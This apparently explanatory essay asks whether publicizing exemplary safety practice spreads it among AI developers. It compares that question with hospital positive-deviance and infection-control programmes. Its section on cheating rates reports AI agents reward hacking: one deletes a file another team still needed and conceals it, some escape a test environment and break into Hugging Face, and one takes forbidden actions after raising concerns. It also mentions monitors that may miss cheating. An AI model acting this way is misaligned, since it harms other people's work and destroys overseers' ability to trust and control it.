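# Does Publicizing Exemplary Safety Practice Spread It Among AI Developers?

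## The claim that good examples spread, and how to tell whether they do

Publicizing exemplary practice means drawing attention to the organisation that does something best, in the expectation that others will copy it. People have tried it with hospitals, factories and whole industries. It has supporters in AI partly because AI companies began publishing their own rules on catastrophic risk in 2023, before any law required them to, and a lot then depended on whether other companies would adopt the better ones.

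### Developers, frameworks and what outsiders can see

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine of these companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French firm Mistral, and the Chinese firms Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

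Some of these companies, and several smaller ones, have published a safety framework, a policy on how the developer identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Most frameworks centre on a promise to put certain protections in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability. One such ability in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is giving significant help to people with an undergraduate-level science background who want to make chemical or biological weapons. For models that can do this, Anthropic plans filters that block dangerous exchanges, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters, and security controls against theft of the model.

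METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a frontier safety policy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found nine recurring elements, but only half of the policies had all nine. All twelve described protections for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Only eight set conditions under which the company would stop developing a model, and only seven committed to testing models in a way that brings out their full abilities.

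Outsiders can see little beyond the published document. Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, but it redacts them for legal, commercial, security and privacy reasons. Its policy requires an outside reviewer only when a report covers very capable models and is heavily redacted, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. A third party also checks each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures worked.

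*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) has this limit because it scored the twelve frameworks on their text alone. It used 65 weighted criteria, most of them borrowed from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for the Canadian company Cohere. This method would score a company too low if it does careful work but writes little about it, and too high if it promises much but does little. For example, xAI said in its framework that it would share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits).

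### Four kinds of publicity

"Publicity" covers at least four activities, which would reach laggards in different ways. A laggard here is a company whose practice is well below that of its peers.

A leader can publish its own practice, as Anthropic deliberately does. Its policy lists "example-setting" among the ways it hopes to advance safety across the industry. Third parties can also praise good practice. The Future of Life Institute's panel lists "progress highlights" for the companies it grades, and in 2026 it credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and OpenAI with strong external testing. It listed none for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, so this kind of praise leaves the weakest companies only other companies' successes to build on. Journalists can have a similar effect, as when TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported the company's reputation as the most cautious in the field.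 METR's *Published company policies* instead gathers the policies in one place for comparison and critique, with a notice that inclusion is not an endorsement.

A ranking publicizes the worst companies as well as the best. The *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic a C+ and three companies failing grades, and the institute that publishes it says it wants to create "reputational pressure". In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung had earlier proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, with a similar aim.

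Private sharing among peers is publicity only in a loose sense, since the public never hears of it. Developers pass on information about threats and protections through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 90% for firm commitments to share information with peers and governments, while seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less. Private sharing can spread know-how that no company would put on its website, but it doesn't embarrass anyone. A ranking can embarrass a company badly but teaches it little unless the raters also explain what to change.

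### The argument for publicity

Anthropic calls the result it hopes for a "race to the top", in which competition pushes developers to strengthen their safeguards. The opposite is a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safeguards to keep up with the others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the idea at length on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). His main example was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Anthropic invested in it early and published the results. By Amodei's account, other companies then set up their own teams, some because the work inspired them and some because "no one wants to look like the irresponsible actor". Recruitment also helped, as Amodei urged researchers who chose Anthropic for its interpretability work to explain their choice to the companies they had turned down.

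This is one interested party's recollection, and interpretability might well have grown anyway. It does show what has to be true for the strategy to work:

1. Observers can recognise exemplary practice.
2. The exemplar publishes enough for others to copy.
3. A company that visibly lags has a reason to improve.
4. Laggards cannot simply free ride, that is, enjoy the reputation the better companies earn for the whole industry without bearing the cost.
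5. Laggards copy the substance of the practice.
6. The exemplar keeps its standard.

Recognising good practice is harder than it sounds, even for researchers in positive deviance, who make a method of learning from unusually successful members of a group. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind (21% to 20%), while AI Lab Watch, another scoring project, had Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. The two projects were measuring different things, since Stelling and colleagues scored only written commitments. Nor does the best practice all sit with the famous names. On 16 of the 65 criteria the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues counted as leading in model capability. G42, for example, had by far the best-documented risk committee. That could mean the leaders have something to learn from smaller companies. It could also mean that ambitious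 promises come cheap to a company whose models are not yet dangerous enough to trigger them. (SaferAI, the organisation where Stelling and colleagues did the scoring, had also helped to write G42's framework, as they disclose.)

Some areas of safety practice offer more to copy than others. A company that adopted the best governance provisions found among the twelve (on who decides, who checks and who can object) would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%. The same exercise yields only 39% for analysing and measuring risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may have an adoption problem, because mature practices exist but companies don't adopt them, while risk analysis may have an innovation problem, because nobody has yet developed practices mature enough to imitate. Publicity could plausibly help with governance, but it can do little for risk analysis until someone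 has a good example to publicize.

Most of the disagreement is over the premises about motive. Companies do care about reputation when it affects hiring or relations with regulators. But a laggard saves money and time by not copying better practice, and it may still benefit from any public trust in the AI industry as a whole. Some frameworks make matters worse by tying a company's own standard to its competitors' behaviour. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk its model adds relative to rivals' models when it decides on a release. Under a rule like that, news of a competitor's low standard gives a company a reason to lower its own, so publicity can weaken safety practice as easily as improve it.

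Amodei said the copying should be "in substance, not just an appearance", and he thought researchers were sophisticated enough to tell the difference. Stelling and colleagues were less sure, and warned that public scoring may itself encourage companies to make strong promises mainly to improve their reputations.

Anthropic, the exemplar here, has not kept its original standard in full. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 version of the company's policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The February 2026 version no longer makes that commitment unilaterally. Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

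### The rival view

The same facts could also mean that leading companies gain a reputation for safety while laggards carry on as before. That reputation is worth money to a company that sells to cautious customers and hires worried researchers, and it is worth most when rivals lack it. Amodei conceded that once others took up interpretability, Anthropic lost a competitive advantage and had to find something new to be known for. On this view, publicity mainly rewards the constant search for distinction, and good practice spreads only as an occasional by-product among companies that were already close behind.

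If researchers who care about safety leave for the company with the best reputation, the laggard loses the employees who would have pressed it to change. Customers may move in the same way. After a few years of successful publicity, the leader would have the demanding staff and clients, and the laggard would face less pressure than before.

Shame also works only on companies that accept the standard. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that Mistral's leaders play down frontier risk and at times dismiss it, and a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to be embarrassed by an F for not preparing for it. The reviewers say Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely leave the matter to government. Rankings that matter a great deal in San Francisco may not influence decision-makers in Paris or Hangzhou.

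Defenders of publicity can fairly reply that laggards have changed course in the past when clients, recruits or regulators began to care, and that publicity is one way such people come to care. Legislators can also copy an example that companies ignored. The two views may each be right about different companies. Both predict good marks for the top companies, but they differ about the companies at the bottom. Steven Adler focused on the bottom in *Clear-Eyed AI* in April 2025, arguing against relying on a race to the top and for minimum practices that "lift up the floor".

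### Measuring spread

The floor is the level of practice of the weakest organisation in a group, and the median is the level of the one in the middle. Stelling and colleagues also use a peer ceiling, the score an organisation would get if it adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion. For example, if one company scores 60 and 10 on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 10 and 40, their overall scores are 35 and 25, but the peer ceiling is 50, the average of 60 and 40. For the twelve real frameworks, the peer ceiling was 54%, three times the median of 18% and well above Anthropic's 34%. A framework could therefore score much higher using only practices that already exist, though Stelling and colleagues caution that a practice that suits one company may not transfer to another.

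A hypothetical example shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose five developers score 34, 25, 18, 12 and 8. In one scenario, publicity prompts only the leader to improve, and its score rises to 45. In another, the leader stays at 34 and the last two companies rise to 18.

| | Scores | Mean | Median | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 34, 25, 18, 12, 8 | 19.4 | 18 | 8 |
| Only the leader improves | 45, 25, 18, 12, 8 | 21.6 | 18 | 8 |
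| The last two improve | 34, 25, 18, 18, 18 | 22.6 | 18 | 18 |

The mean rises by 2.2 points in one future and 3.2 in the other, so the averages alone would suggest that the industry was getting safer at a broadly similar rate in both. The median does not change in either. Only the lowest score distinguishes the future in which good practice spread from the one in which the best company improved.

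The floor can also mislead, because it depends on who is in the group. If the developer at 8 withdrew from the rating, the floor would rise to 12 and the mean to 22.25 even though no company had improved. In the real scores, Cohere's 8% was the lowest among companies that had published a framework, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had published none, which earns zero on the same scale. The floor also doesn't measure how dangerous the weakest company's models are. Poor practice at a developer far behind the frontier may matter less than middling practice at a leading one, so it helps to ask which companies score lowest as well as how low they score.

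All the numbers so far measure adoption on paper, where a company publishes a policy or commitment resembling the exemplar's. Adoption in practice means doing what the exemplar does, with the necessary resources and authority. Anthropic's policy provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant development and deployment decisions and oversees the resources for carrying out the policy. Another company could easily copy that text, but to copy the practice it would have to give someone the authority to delay a product launch. An outsider would probably learn whether it had done so only from an audit, a leak or an accident.

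### What would count as evidence of cause

Suppose a laggard does improve after a rival wins praise. Three things would help to show that the publicity caused it.

Timing is the easiest evidence to check. The improvement has to come after the publicity, and the company should not already have been working on it. The AI industry also has more evidence of this kind than any other. For instance, Anthropic (2026) judges that its policy encouraged rivals, on the grounds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months.

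A comparison group is much harder to find. Ideally, it would consist of similar companies that had never heard about the exemplar, so their progress would show what happens without publicity. But there are only about a dozen frontier developers, and they all read the same news. One partial substitute is to use companies that were rated later than others. The Future of Life Institute rated six companies in 2024 and nine in 2026, so a company added later can serve for a while as a comparison for those already rated. Another is to compare practices within a single company. If the company is copying, it should improve more on the practices the exemplar displayed than on those nobody publicized.

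Companies can adopt similar safety policies without imitating one another. METR, which is not a developer, introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish such policies, and four more joined later. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have since given companies legal reasons to write them. A framework published after these events may owe little to Anthropic's example. Models at several companies may also reach the same dangerous ability at about the same time, which would prompt similar safeguards without any copying.

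Scores can change for reasons unrelated to safety, too. SaferAI based its first ratings, in 2024, on every public document a company had issued and its later ones on frameworks alone, so a difference between them could reflect the change in method. A company that did unusually badly in one round, partly because raters' close calls went against it, will tend to do somewhat better in the next. A company can also rise in rank because another fell. Meta went from sixth to fourth in the institute's index between the winter of 2025 and the summer of 2026, but its grade only went from D to D+, while xAI dropped from fourth to seventh.

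## Finding exemplary practice: positive deviance

Raters who compare AI companies mostly look for exemplary practice in the companies' own documents. Public-health researchers have a stricter method, called positive deviance. They first identify people who get exceptionally good results under the same constraints as everyone around them, then find out what those people do differently and help others do the same.

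### What counts as a positive deviant

*The Positive Deviance Approach* (Baxter and Lawton, 2022) sets two main tests for a positive deviant, who must do exceptionally well on some measure while facing constraints similar to other people's. *What methods are used to apply positive deviance within healthcare organisations?* (Baxter, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) found four recurring ideas in health researchers' definitions: high performance, uncommon behaviour, leadership by the community itself, and solutions that existing resources can sustain. Few definitions contained all four, and some articles offered no definition.

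The rule about similar constraints excludes many impressive organisations. Baxter and Lawton imagine a search that finds five outstanding maternity units, one of which is a specialist centre with extra funding and first choice of junior doctors. The investigators should leave that unit out because, although its results may be excellent, other units would mostly need more money to copy it.

Positive deviance therefore differs from best practice, benchmarking and market leadership. "Best practice" usually means a method that experts recommend, whether or not anyone in the group already manages to use it. Benchmarking compares an organisation's figures with those of its peers, which can reveal a gap without explaining it. A market leader has the most customers or the strongest product, often because it has more money. A small hospital with an ordinary budget and an infection rate a third of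 the usual could be a positive deviant even if nobody outside its district had heard of it.

### Child nutrition in Vietnam

Nutrition researchers began using the term "positive deviance" in the 1960s, and a project in Vietnam made the method famous. In 1991, according to *The Vietnam Story*, an account on the Positive Deviance Collaborative's website, government officials asked Jerry Sternin, the new local director of the charity Save the Children, for a large programme against child malnutrition that would show results within six months. Officials had already seen the gains from feeding programmes fade once they ended. IIED's *The Positive Deviance approach to malnutrition* (2013) records that Sternin and his wife Monique began in four villages with 20,000 inhabitants, where more than 1,200 of the 2,000 children under three were malnourished.

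Volunteers weighed the children, and small local teams then visited poor families whose children were nonetheless well nourished. They asked what the children ate, how often, and who looked after them. Some mothers added tiny shrimps and crabs from the rice paddies to the cooking pot. These cost nothing, but most villagers thought them unsuitable for small children. The mothers were also careful about hygiene when they prepared food.

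Telling other families about the shrimps was only a small part of the programme. Mothers of malnourished children came to a neighbour's house every day for two weeks to cook together and feed their children. Each mother had to bring food to take part, so she practised the new habit as well as hearing about it. Volunteers weighed the children at the end and invited back those who had not grown.

Later writers give different figures for the results. Baxter and Lawton report a 74% fall in severe malnutrition among children under three. Bradley, Curry and colleagues (2009), in *Research in action*, give 75% for child malnutrition generally, and a 2026 review, *Leveraging the Positive Deviance Approach to Drive Behavior Change in Noncommunicable Diseases*, gives 85%. The most informative figures come from October 1995, when Vietnam's National Institute of Nutrition compared the project area with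 a similar area nearby, which allows for improvements that were happening anyway. It found 40% less malnutrition overall and 68% less severe malnutrition in the project area. These reductions are smaller than the others but still very large.

The contribution of the copied habits is harder to measure because the programme also dewormed children, handed out vitamin A and iron, and lent laying hens to families whose children failed to recover. Bradley and colleagues cite a later randomised trial as support, but its title limits the gains in growth to "younger, more malnourished children". The improvement seems to have lasted after the charity left, though researchers checking three and four years later surveyed only 46 households in the former project area and 25 in a neighbouring one.

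### Four stages in hospitals

Bradley and colleagues adapted the method for hospitals. They studied treatment for a type of heart attack in which doctors must quickly reopen a blocked artery, usually with a small balloon. A national guideline set a 90-minute target for door-to-balloon time, the time from the patient's arrival to this treatment. In 2004 and 2005, fewer than half of patients received treatment in time, and that share had barely changed for years, but some hospitals met the target regularly.

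The first stage is to identify exceptional performers from outcome data. The team used a national registry to find about 35 hospitals with a median time of 90 minutes or less over their last 50 cases. It then favoured those that had improved most in the previous four years, because their staff could describe how they had improved.

In the second stage, researchers study the chosen organisations closely to form hypotheses. The team visited eleven hospitals, stopping when new visits no longer produced new ideas, and interviewed 122 people, from cardiologists to ambulance staff.

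The third stage tests the hypotheses on a larger sample. The team surveyed 365 randomly selected hospitals about their procedures and compared the answers with the hospitals' times. Five procedures had a measurable association with faster treatment:

| Procedure | Minutes saved |
|---|---|
| Emergency doctors, rather than cardiologists, call in the treatment team | 8 |
| One phone call summons the whole team | 14 |
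| The hospital calls the team while the patient is still in the ambulance | 15 |
| Staff must arrive within 20 to 30 minutes of the call, rather than later | 16 |
| Staff get immediate feedback on their times | 9 |

A sixth strategy, having a senior cardiologist always on site, also made the final list. According to Baxter and Lawton, the survey covered 28 strategies, so the test removed most of them, but probably not every useless one. At the threshold the team used, a useless strategy has a one-in-twenty chance of passing, so if all 28 were useless, one or two would pass on average. A survey also can't establish cause, because well-run hospitals may both treat patients quickly and have good procedures.

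In the last stage, researchers spread the findings with the help of the people who will use them. The American College of Cardiology ran a national campaign with 38 partner bodies, and about 1,000 of the 1,400 hospitals that performed the procedure joined. By 2008, about 75% of patients received treatment in time. This can't all be attributed to the campaign, because Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had also begun publishing hospitals' times and paying modest rewards for good ones.

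Nothing in the table is as surprising as the shrimps. Baxter and Lawton say this is typical of health care, where studies of exceptional performers tend to find methods that people already know but don't use everywhere. In health care, positive deviance may be little more than a careful way to identify good practice and the conditions that support it.

### What the reviews found

Few studies go as far as the heart-attack project did. When Baxter and colleagues searched the literature up to September 2014, they found 818 articles and kept 37, which described 22 separate projects. Most articles covered only the first two stages, finding good performers and suggesting reasons for their success. Only six articles tested the suggestions to any extent, and three of those tested them only at the original site. Six articles, including some of the same ones, reported spreading the findings, usually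 with little detail.

The reviewers also scored each article's quality, including whether the researchers had justified their sample size and methods. The average score was 23.3%, and the highest was 50%. Seven projects studied only the good performers, so their researchers couldn't know whether ordinary organisations did the same things. One study classed 40% of its sample as positive deviants, which is a large share to call exceptional. The reviewers acknowledge that some of the low scores may reflect bad reporting rather than bad research. Some projects may also have reached the later stages after the search ended.

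The few controlled studies of the method have mixed results. In one that Baxter and Lawton describe, researchers asked good performers on three randomly chosen wards to help spread their ideas for preventing infections. Staff attitudes to safety held steady on those wards and declined on three comparison wards, but infection rates did not differ. In a trial in two Brazilian hospital units, the unit that used the method had nearly twice as much hand cleaning and fewer infections. *Implementing behavior change in healthcare epidemiology and antimicrobial stewardship* describes a review of 14 infection-control studies, eight of which reported better hand hygiene, but all 14 were observational or quasi-experimental. These results make the method worth trying but are far from showing that it works better than other ways of improving care.

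### The lucky hospital

All of this depends on the first stage, where outcome data can mislead. Suppose 100 hospitals each treat 200 patients a year, and every patient has the same 5% chance of dying. Each hospital would average ten deaths a year, and none is better than the others.

Results still vary by chance. A given hospital will record four deaths or fewer in about 2.6% of years. With 100 hospitals, there is a 93% chance that at least one will do so. In a typical year, the hospital with the fewest deaths records three, and the one with the most will probably record 18 or more. A league table would show death rates from 1.5% to 9%, and journalists would ask the top hospital what it does differently. It could offer an explanation, since every hospital has a checklist or an inspiring head nurse.

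Suppose one of the 100 hospitals really is better, with a true death rate of 3%. It will record four deaths or fewer in 28% of years. In an average year, two or three of the 99 ordinary hospitals will do the same by luck, so about nine in ten of the hospitals with such a good result are ordinary.

Several years of data make it much easier to tell a better hospital from a lucky one. The chance that any of the 100 identical hospitals records four deaths or fewer two years running is about 7%, and for three years running it is about 0.2%. Pooling the years also works. Over five years an ordinary hospital treats 1,000 patients, of whom 50 die on average, and the luckiest of the 99 will probably record 33 or 34 deaths. The better hospital averages 30, so it will usually have the fewest. Only nine of the 22 projects in the 2016 review looked at performance over time, commonly for one or two years.

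A more sensitive measure also helps. Death is rare, so whether a given patient survived usually reveals little about a hospital's quality, whereas every heart-attack patient has a door-to-balloon time.

Risk adjustment accounts for real differences between patients, which more data won't remove. Statisticians estimate each patient's chance of dying from facts such as age and other illnesses, then add up the chances to get an expected number of deaths. A hospital with eight deaths where 16 were expected has done better than one with four deaths where four were expected, although its raw death rate is twice as high. Baxter and Lawton warn that different adjustments can lead to different hospitals being ranked best, and that some differences always go unmeasured.

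The measure itself may be wrong, as another of their examples shows. If a psychiatric unit reports few injuries from physical restraint, its staff may be skilled at calming patients, or they may be over-medicating them. An investigator who looked only at injuries might recommend over-medication to other units.

### Do AI developers fit?

Bradley and colleagues recommend positive deviance when people agree on a performance measure, some organisations are consistently excellent, those organisations share their methods, and there are enough organisations for a statistical test. The AI industry does not meet most of these conditions.

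Ranking developers by their published frameworks is like ranking hospitals by their written handwashing policies, without their infection rates. The frameworks exist to prevent catastrophes, and no developer has caused one on the scale they address, so comparing outcomes gives almost no evidence about which developer is safest.

Leaders' resources are also a problem, because the leading developers have money, computing power and specialist staff that smaller ones may lack. If a leader tests its models more thoroughly because it can afford to, a poorer company learns little that it can use. The objection is weaker for inexpensive practices, such as giving a named person the power to delay a release or publishing test results on time, though these may cause delay and embarrassment. G42's well-documented risk committee is a better candidate here than an expensive testing programme, because G42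 is outside the group of most capable developers, but nobody has shown that the committee makes G42's models safer.

Even with a good measure, researchers could compare only about a dozen companies. The heart-attack team needed hundreds of hospitals to separate the useful procedures from the rest. AI companies also guard their training methods as trade secrets, and Bradley and colleagues say the approach is unlikely to produce meaningful results in industries that keep such secrets.

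### Cheating rates as a test case

One recent set of measurements comes closer to an outcome. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a start-up that tests the safety and security of AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. One of its tests covers "reward hacking", in which an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps) cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose job was to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

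Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. Some of the results, including two from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, were:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
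| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These numbers have advantages over framework scores. An outsider measured what the models did, and every model faced the same scenarios, so no developer could look good by being tested on easier ones. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

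Luck could explain some of the smaller gaps. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, according to Faisal, but five runs of one scenario give less information than one run each of five different scenarios. A model that always cheated in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the other 23 would score 8.0%, so replacing those two scenarios could change its score a lot. The gap between 0.8% and 1.1% means very little, but the gap between 8.0% and 62.8% is far too large for this kind of luck to explain.

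That makes Google hard to classify. Its Gemini 4 Neon does much better than Grok 4.7, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash does worse. The three Google models in the table average 29.8%, or 13.3% without the older Flash model, so Google's rank among companies would depend on which models the rater included. Faisal's article opens by contrasting OpenAI's 0.8% with Google's 62.8%. Those figures are for the best and worst models in the ranking, but a reader could easily take them for a comparison of the two companies.

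OpenAI is the clearest candidate for an exemplar, since its models took the four lowest places and several good results are less likely to be luck than one. Its wider record is less clean. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while looking for the answers to a security test. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has also measured cheating in cybersecurity tests, using an automated monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions. It treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway. A low cheating rate could mean that a model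 is honest or, as with the psychiatric unit, that the problem has moved somewhere the measure doesn't cover.

Even if OpenAI's lead is real, it probably comes from training methods that competitors can't see and can't infer from a cheating rate. Anthropic, whose framework scored highest of the twelve, did worse than OpenAI on this test, though the frameworks weren't meant to predict cheating on ordinary tasks. The AI industry has published safety practices and a few outcomes, but not yet evidence linking the two.

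The closest thing to a positive-deviance study might be for Google to compare its own teams. Bradley and colleagues suggest that organisations can look for top performers among their own units. Teams inside one company can read each other's training records, and they share far more constraints than Google shares with a small developer. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, since Neon is newer and Google designs its Flash models to be fast and cheap. But Google's engineers could check how much of the gap comes from age, from cost, and from something the Neon team did that the Flash team could copy.

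## What hospitals needed in order to copy good practice

Google's engineers can ask the colleagues who trained Gemini 4 Neon how they did it, but most organisations that want to copy an exemplar have only what it publishes. The case for publicity depends on that being enough. Hospitals are a good test of this, because doctors publish their methods in detail and researchers have measured what happened when other hospitals tried to use them.

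### The Michigan Keystone project

A central line is a thin tube that doctors insert into a large vein to give drugs and fluids close to the heart. Bacteria sometimes get into the blood through it. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, estimated that such infections might kill up to 28,000 patients a year in American intensive care units. Their project in Michigan, called Keystone, asked staff to take five precautions:

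- wash their hands
- use full sterile barriers, such as gowns, gloves and drapes
- clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic
- avoid the vein in the groin if possible
- remove lines that the patient no longer needs

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended all five practices, so any hospital could have adopted them without joining a program. In *Explaining Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) describe Keystone's checklist as one part of a much larger effort, and they call the popular view that it deserved most of the credit a myth.

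Each intensive care unit named at least one doctor and one nurse to lead the work. These leaders joined coaching calls every other week and statewide meetings twice a year. Staff put everything needed to insert a line on a single cart. A nurse watched each insertion and, except in an emergency, could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Infection-control staff from outside the unit counted infections by a national definition, and the unit's team saw the results every month. A federal agency paid for most of the project, and the hospitals supplied the staff.

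Some of the obstacles were ordinary. When the project began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their central-line kits. A doctor at one of the other 54 could have known the guideline and still opened a kit without chlorhexidine. The project's leaders wrote to the hospitals' chief executives and asked them to stock it. Six weeks later, 56 hospitals had it in the building and 43 kept it on the carts.

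The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a central line for one day) to 1.4 about a year and a half later. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. A median of zero is less impressive than it sounds, because a typical unit had only about 500 catheter-days in three months. At a rate of 1.4 per 1,000, it would record no infections in about half of all three-month periods. Using a statistical model, Pronovost and colleagues estimated an overall reduction of 66%.

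The study had no comparison group. Every team wanted to take part and choose its own starting date, so the researchers could not assign units at random. Of the 103 units that reported data, 48 had no figures from before the project, mostly because they started immediately. The missing data probably does not explain the result, since the reduction was even larger (85%) in the 53 units with continuous data. Nobody checked how often staff followed the checklist, and the researchers could not tell which parts of the project mattered.

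Two later studies with comparison groups, described in *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013), make it more likely that the Keystone project worked. In one, deaths in hospital fell more at Keystone hospitals than at 364 others in the surrounding region, though deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. In the other, a randomised trial outside Michigan, hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend.

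### How Keystone won cooperation

*Explaining Michigan* offers a theory of why staff cooperated. Its five authors, two of whom were among the project's leaders, developed the theory after the project had finished, without observers' notes from the wards. The account is therefore partly the leaders' own view of their success, but it records details that the original paper left out.

Before a hospital's units could join, its chief executive had to sign a letter of commitment, and the hospital had to name a project leader, usually a nurse manager, who would spend about a tenth of the working week on the project. Forty units signed up at first, and others asked to join as word spread. The authors think many of the later units joined because staying out had become embarrassing.

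The leaders could also be firm. If a unit failed to send its data, they contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if the data still did not arrive, they asked the unit to withdraw. No unit withdrew. The leaders told nurses to phone them if a doctor refused to stop an unsafe insertion. No nurse ever called, but some said that threatening to call worked very well. A few doctors called to complain that the project was "fomenting revolution among nurses".

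Each unit saw its own infection rate beside the anonymous rates of the others, and some teams then identified themselves to one another to compare methods. The leaders never published any unit's rate, so public shame played no part. Peer pressure came from people who met twice a year and expected to meet again.

The authors argue that if units joined because their peers were joining, the usual approach of publicizing a few "beacons" or "showcases" may struggle to win followers. They suggest recruiting many organisations at once so that the rest feel left out. Nobody has tested the two approaches against each other, but the beacon model is close to what supporters of publicity propose for AI.

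### England tries to match Michigan

England's National Health Service set out to copy Keystone directly. Its programme, Matching Michigan, ran from April 2009 to March 2011 in more than 200 intensive care units, which joined in four groups at different times. Units still waiting to join served as a comparison group, which Keystone had lacked.

The programme had little measurable effect beyond a trend that was already under way. According to Dixon-Woods and colleagues' 2013 paper, the rate in adult units fell by 60%, from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group to 1.48 overall at the end, almost the same as Michigan's 1.4. But units waiting to join improved just as quickly as those that had joined, and each new group started at about the rate the previous group had reached. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, also fell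 at the same pace.

The waiting units were an imperfect comparison, since their staff had probably heard of Keystone and could start copying it early. The programme's effect may therefore have been larger than measured. Dixon-Woods and colleagues also think that Keystone's fame helped create the pressure on English hospitals to improve. If so, publicity contributed to the general trend.

However, English hospitals had other reasons to improve. The government had required them to report certain infections since 2001, and a 2006 law gave a regulator new powers to inspect infection control. In 2007, the health department made almost the same list of precautions official policy, and from 2009 some hospitals had part of their income tied to showing that they complied. Nobody can separate the effects of these pressures from the effect of hearing about Michigan with the available evidence.

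The Michigan and English programmes looked alike on paper but differed in how they worked:

| | Keystone | Matching Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | A university and the state's hospital association | A government agency |
| Meetings | All units together every six months | Two training days for each group |
| Group calls | Throughout the project | Organisers stopped them early because few people joined |
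| Who counted infections | Infection-control staff from outside the unit | Each unit chose its own method |
| The checklist | New to the units | Mostly two-year-old government policy |

For *Explaining Matching Michigan*, researchers spent about 910 hours in 19 units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. Staff in one unit said the programme had transformed their work. It had boosted existing efforts in five units and changed little in eleven.

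In England, only eight of the 17 participating units realised that staff were supposed to use the checklist while inserting the line. The others thought it was a form for auditing the work afterwards, and only two units used it consistently as intended. Even so, hygiene was mostly good in all 19 units, including the two that had never joined the programme. Staff had learned the precautions from earlier campaigns over the better part of a decade, without most of the support that came with them in Michigan.

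In the transformed unit, earlier attempts to improve had failed. When staff began counting infections, they were shocked to find a much higher rate than they had expected. A young senior doctor built a team of doctors and nurses and had nurses watch both senior and junior doctors insert lines. Staff at some of the eleven low-impact units also found high rates but dismissed them as bad data. Staff at others in that group found low rates and took them as proof that nothing needed to change, although their counts were not always reliable. One junior doctor described inserting lines with only a pair of gloves because a senior doctor did it that way and would not allow anything else.

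The researchers visited each unit once, did not formally audit its practice and could not verify its infection rates. One of them had been the programme's senior clinical adviser. They also relied on staff to report what had influenced them, which people do not always judge well. But the finding that eight units understood the checklist and only two used it properly does not depend on anyone's opinion of the programme.

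Other countries also copied Keystone. In Spain, *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections* credits a programme that began in 192 units in 2009 with halving the risk of these infections in 18 months. England's experience suggests that we would need a comparison group to know how much of that drop the programme caused.

### The heart-attack campaign

The campaign to speed up heart-attack treatment started from the practices of the fastest hospitals, which Bradley and colleagues had used positive deviance to identify and test. It is the best example of exemplary practice spreading from a few organisations to most of an industry, so how its organisers shared the findings matters.

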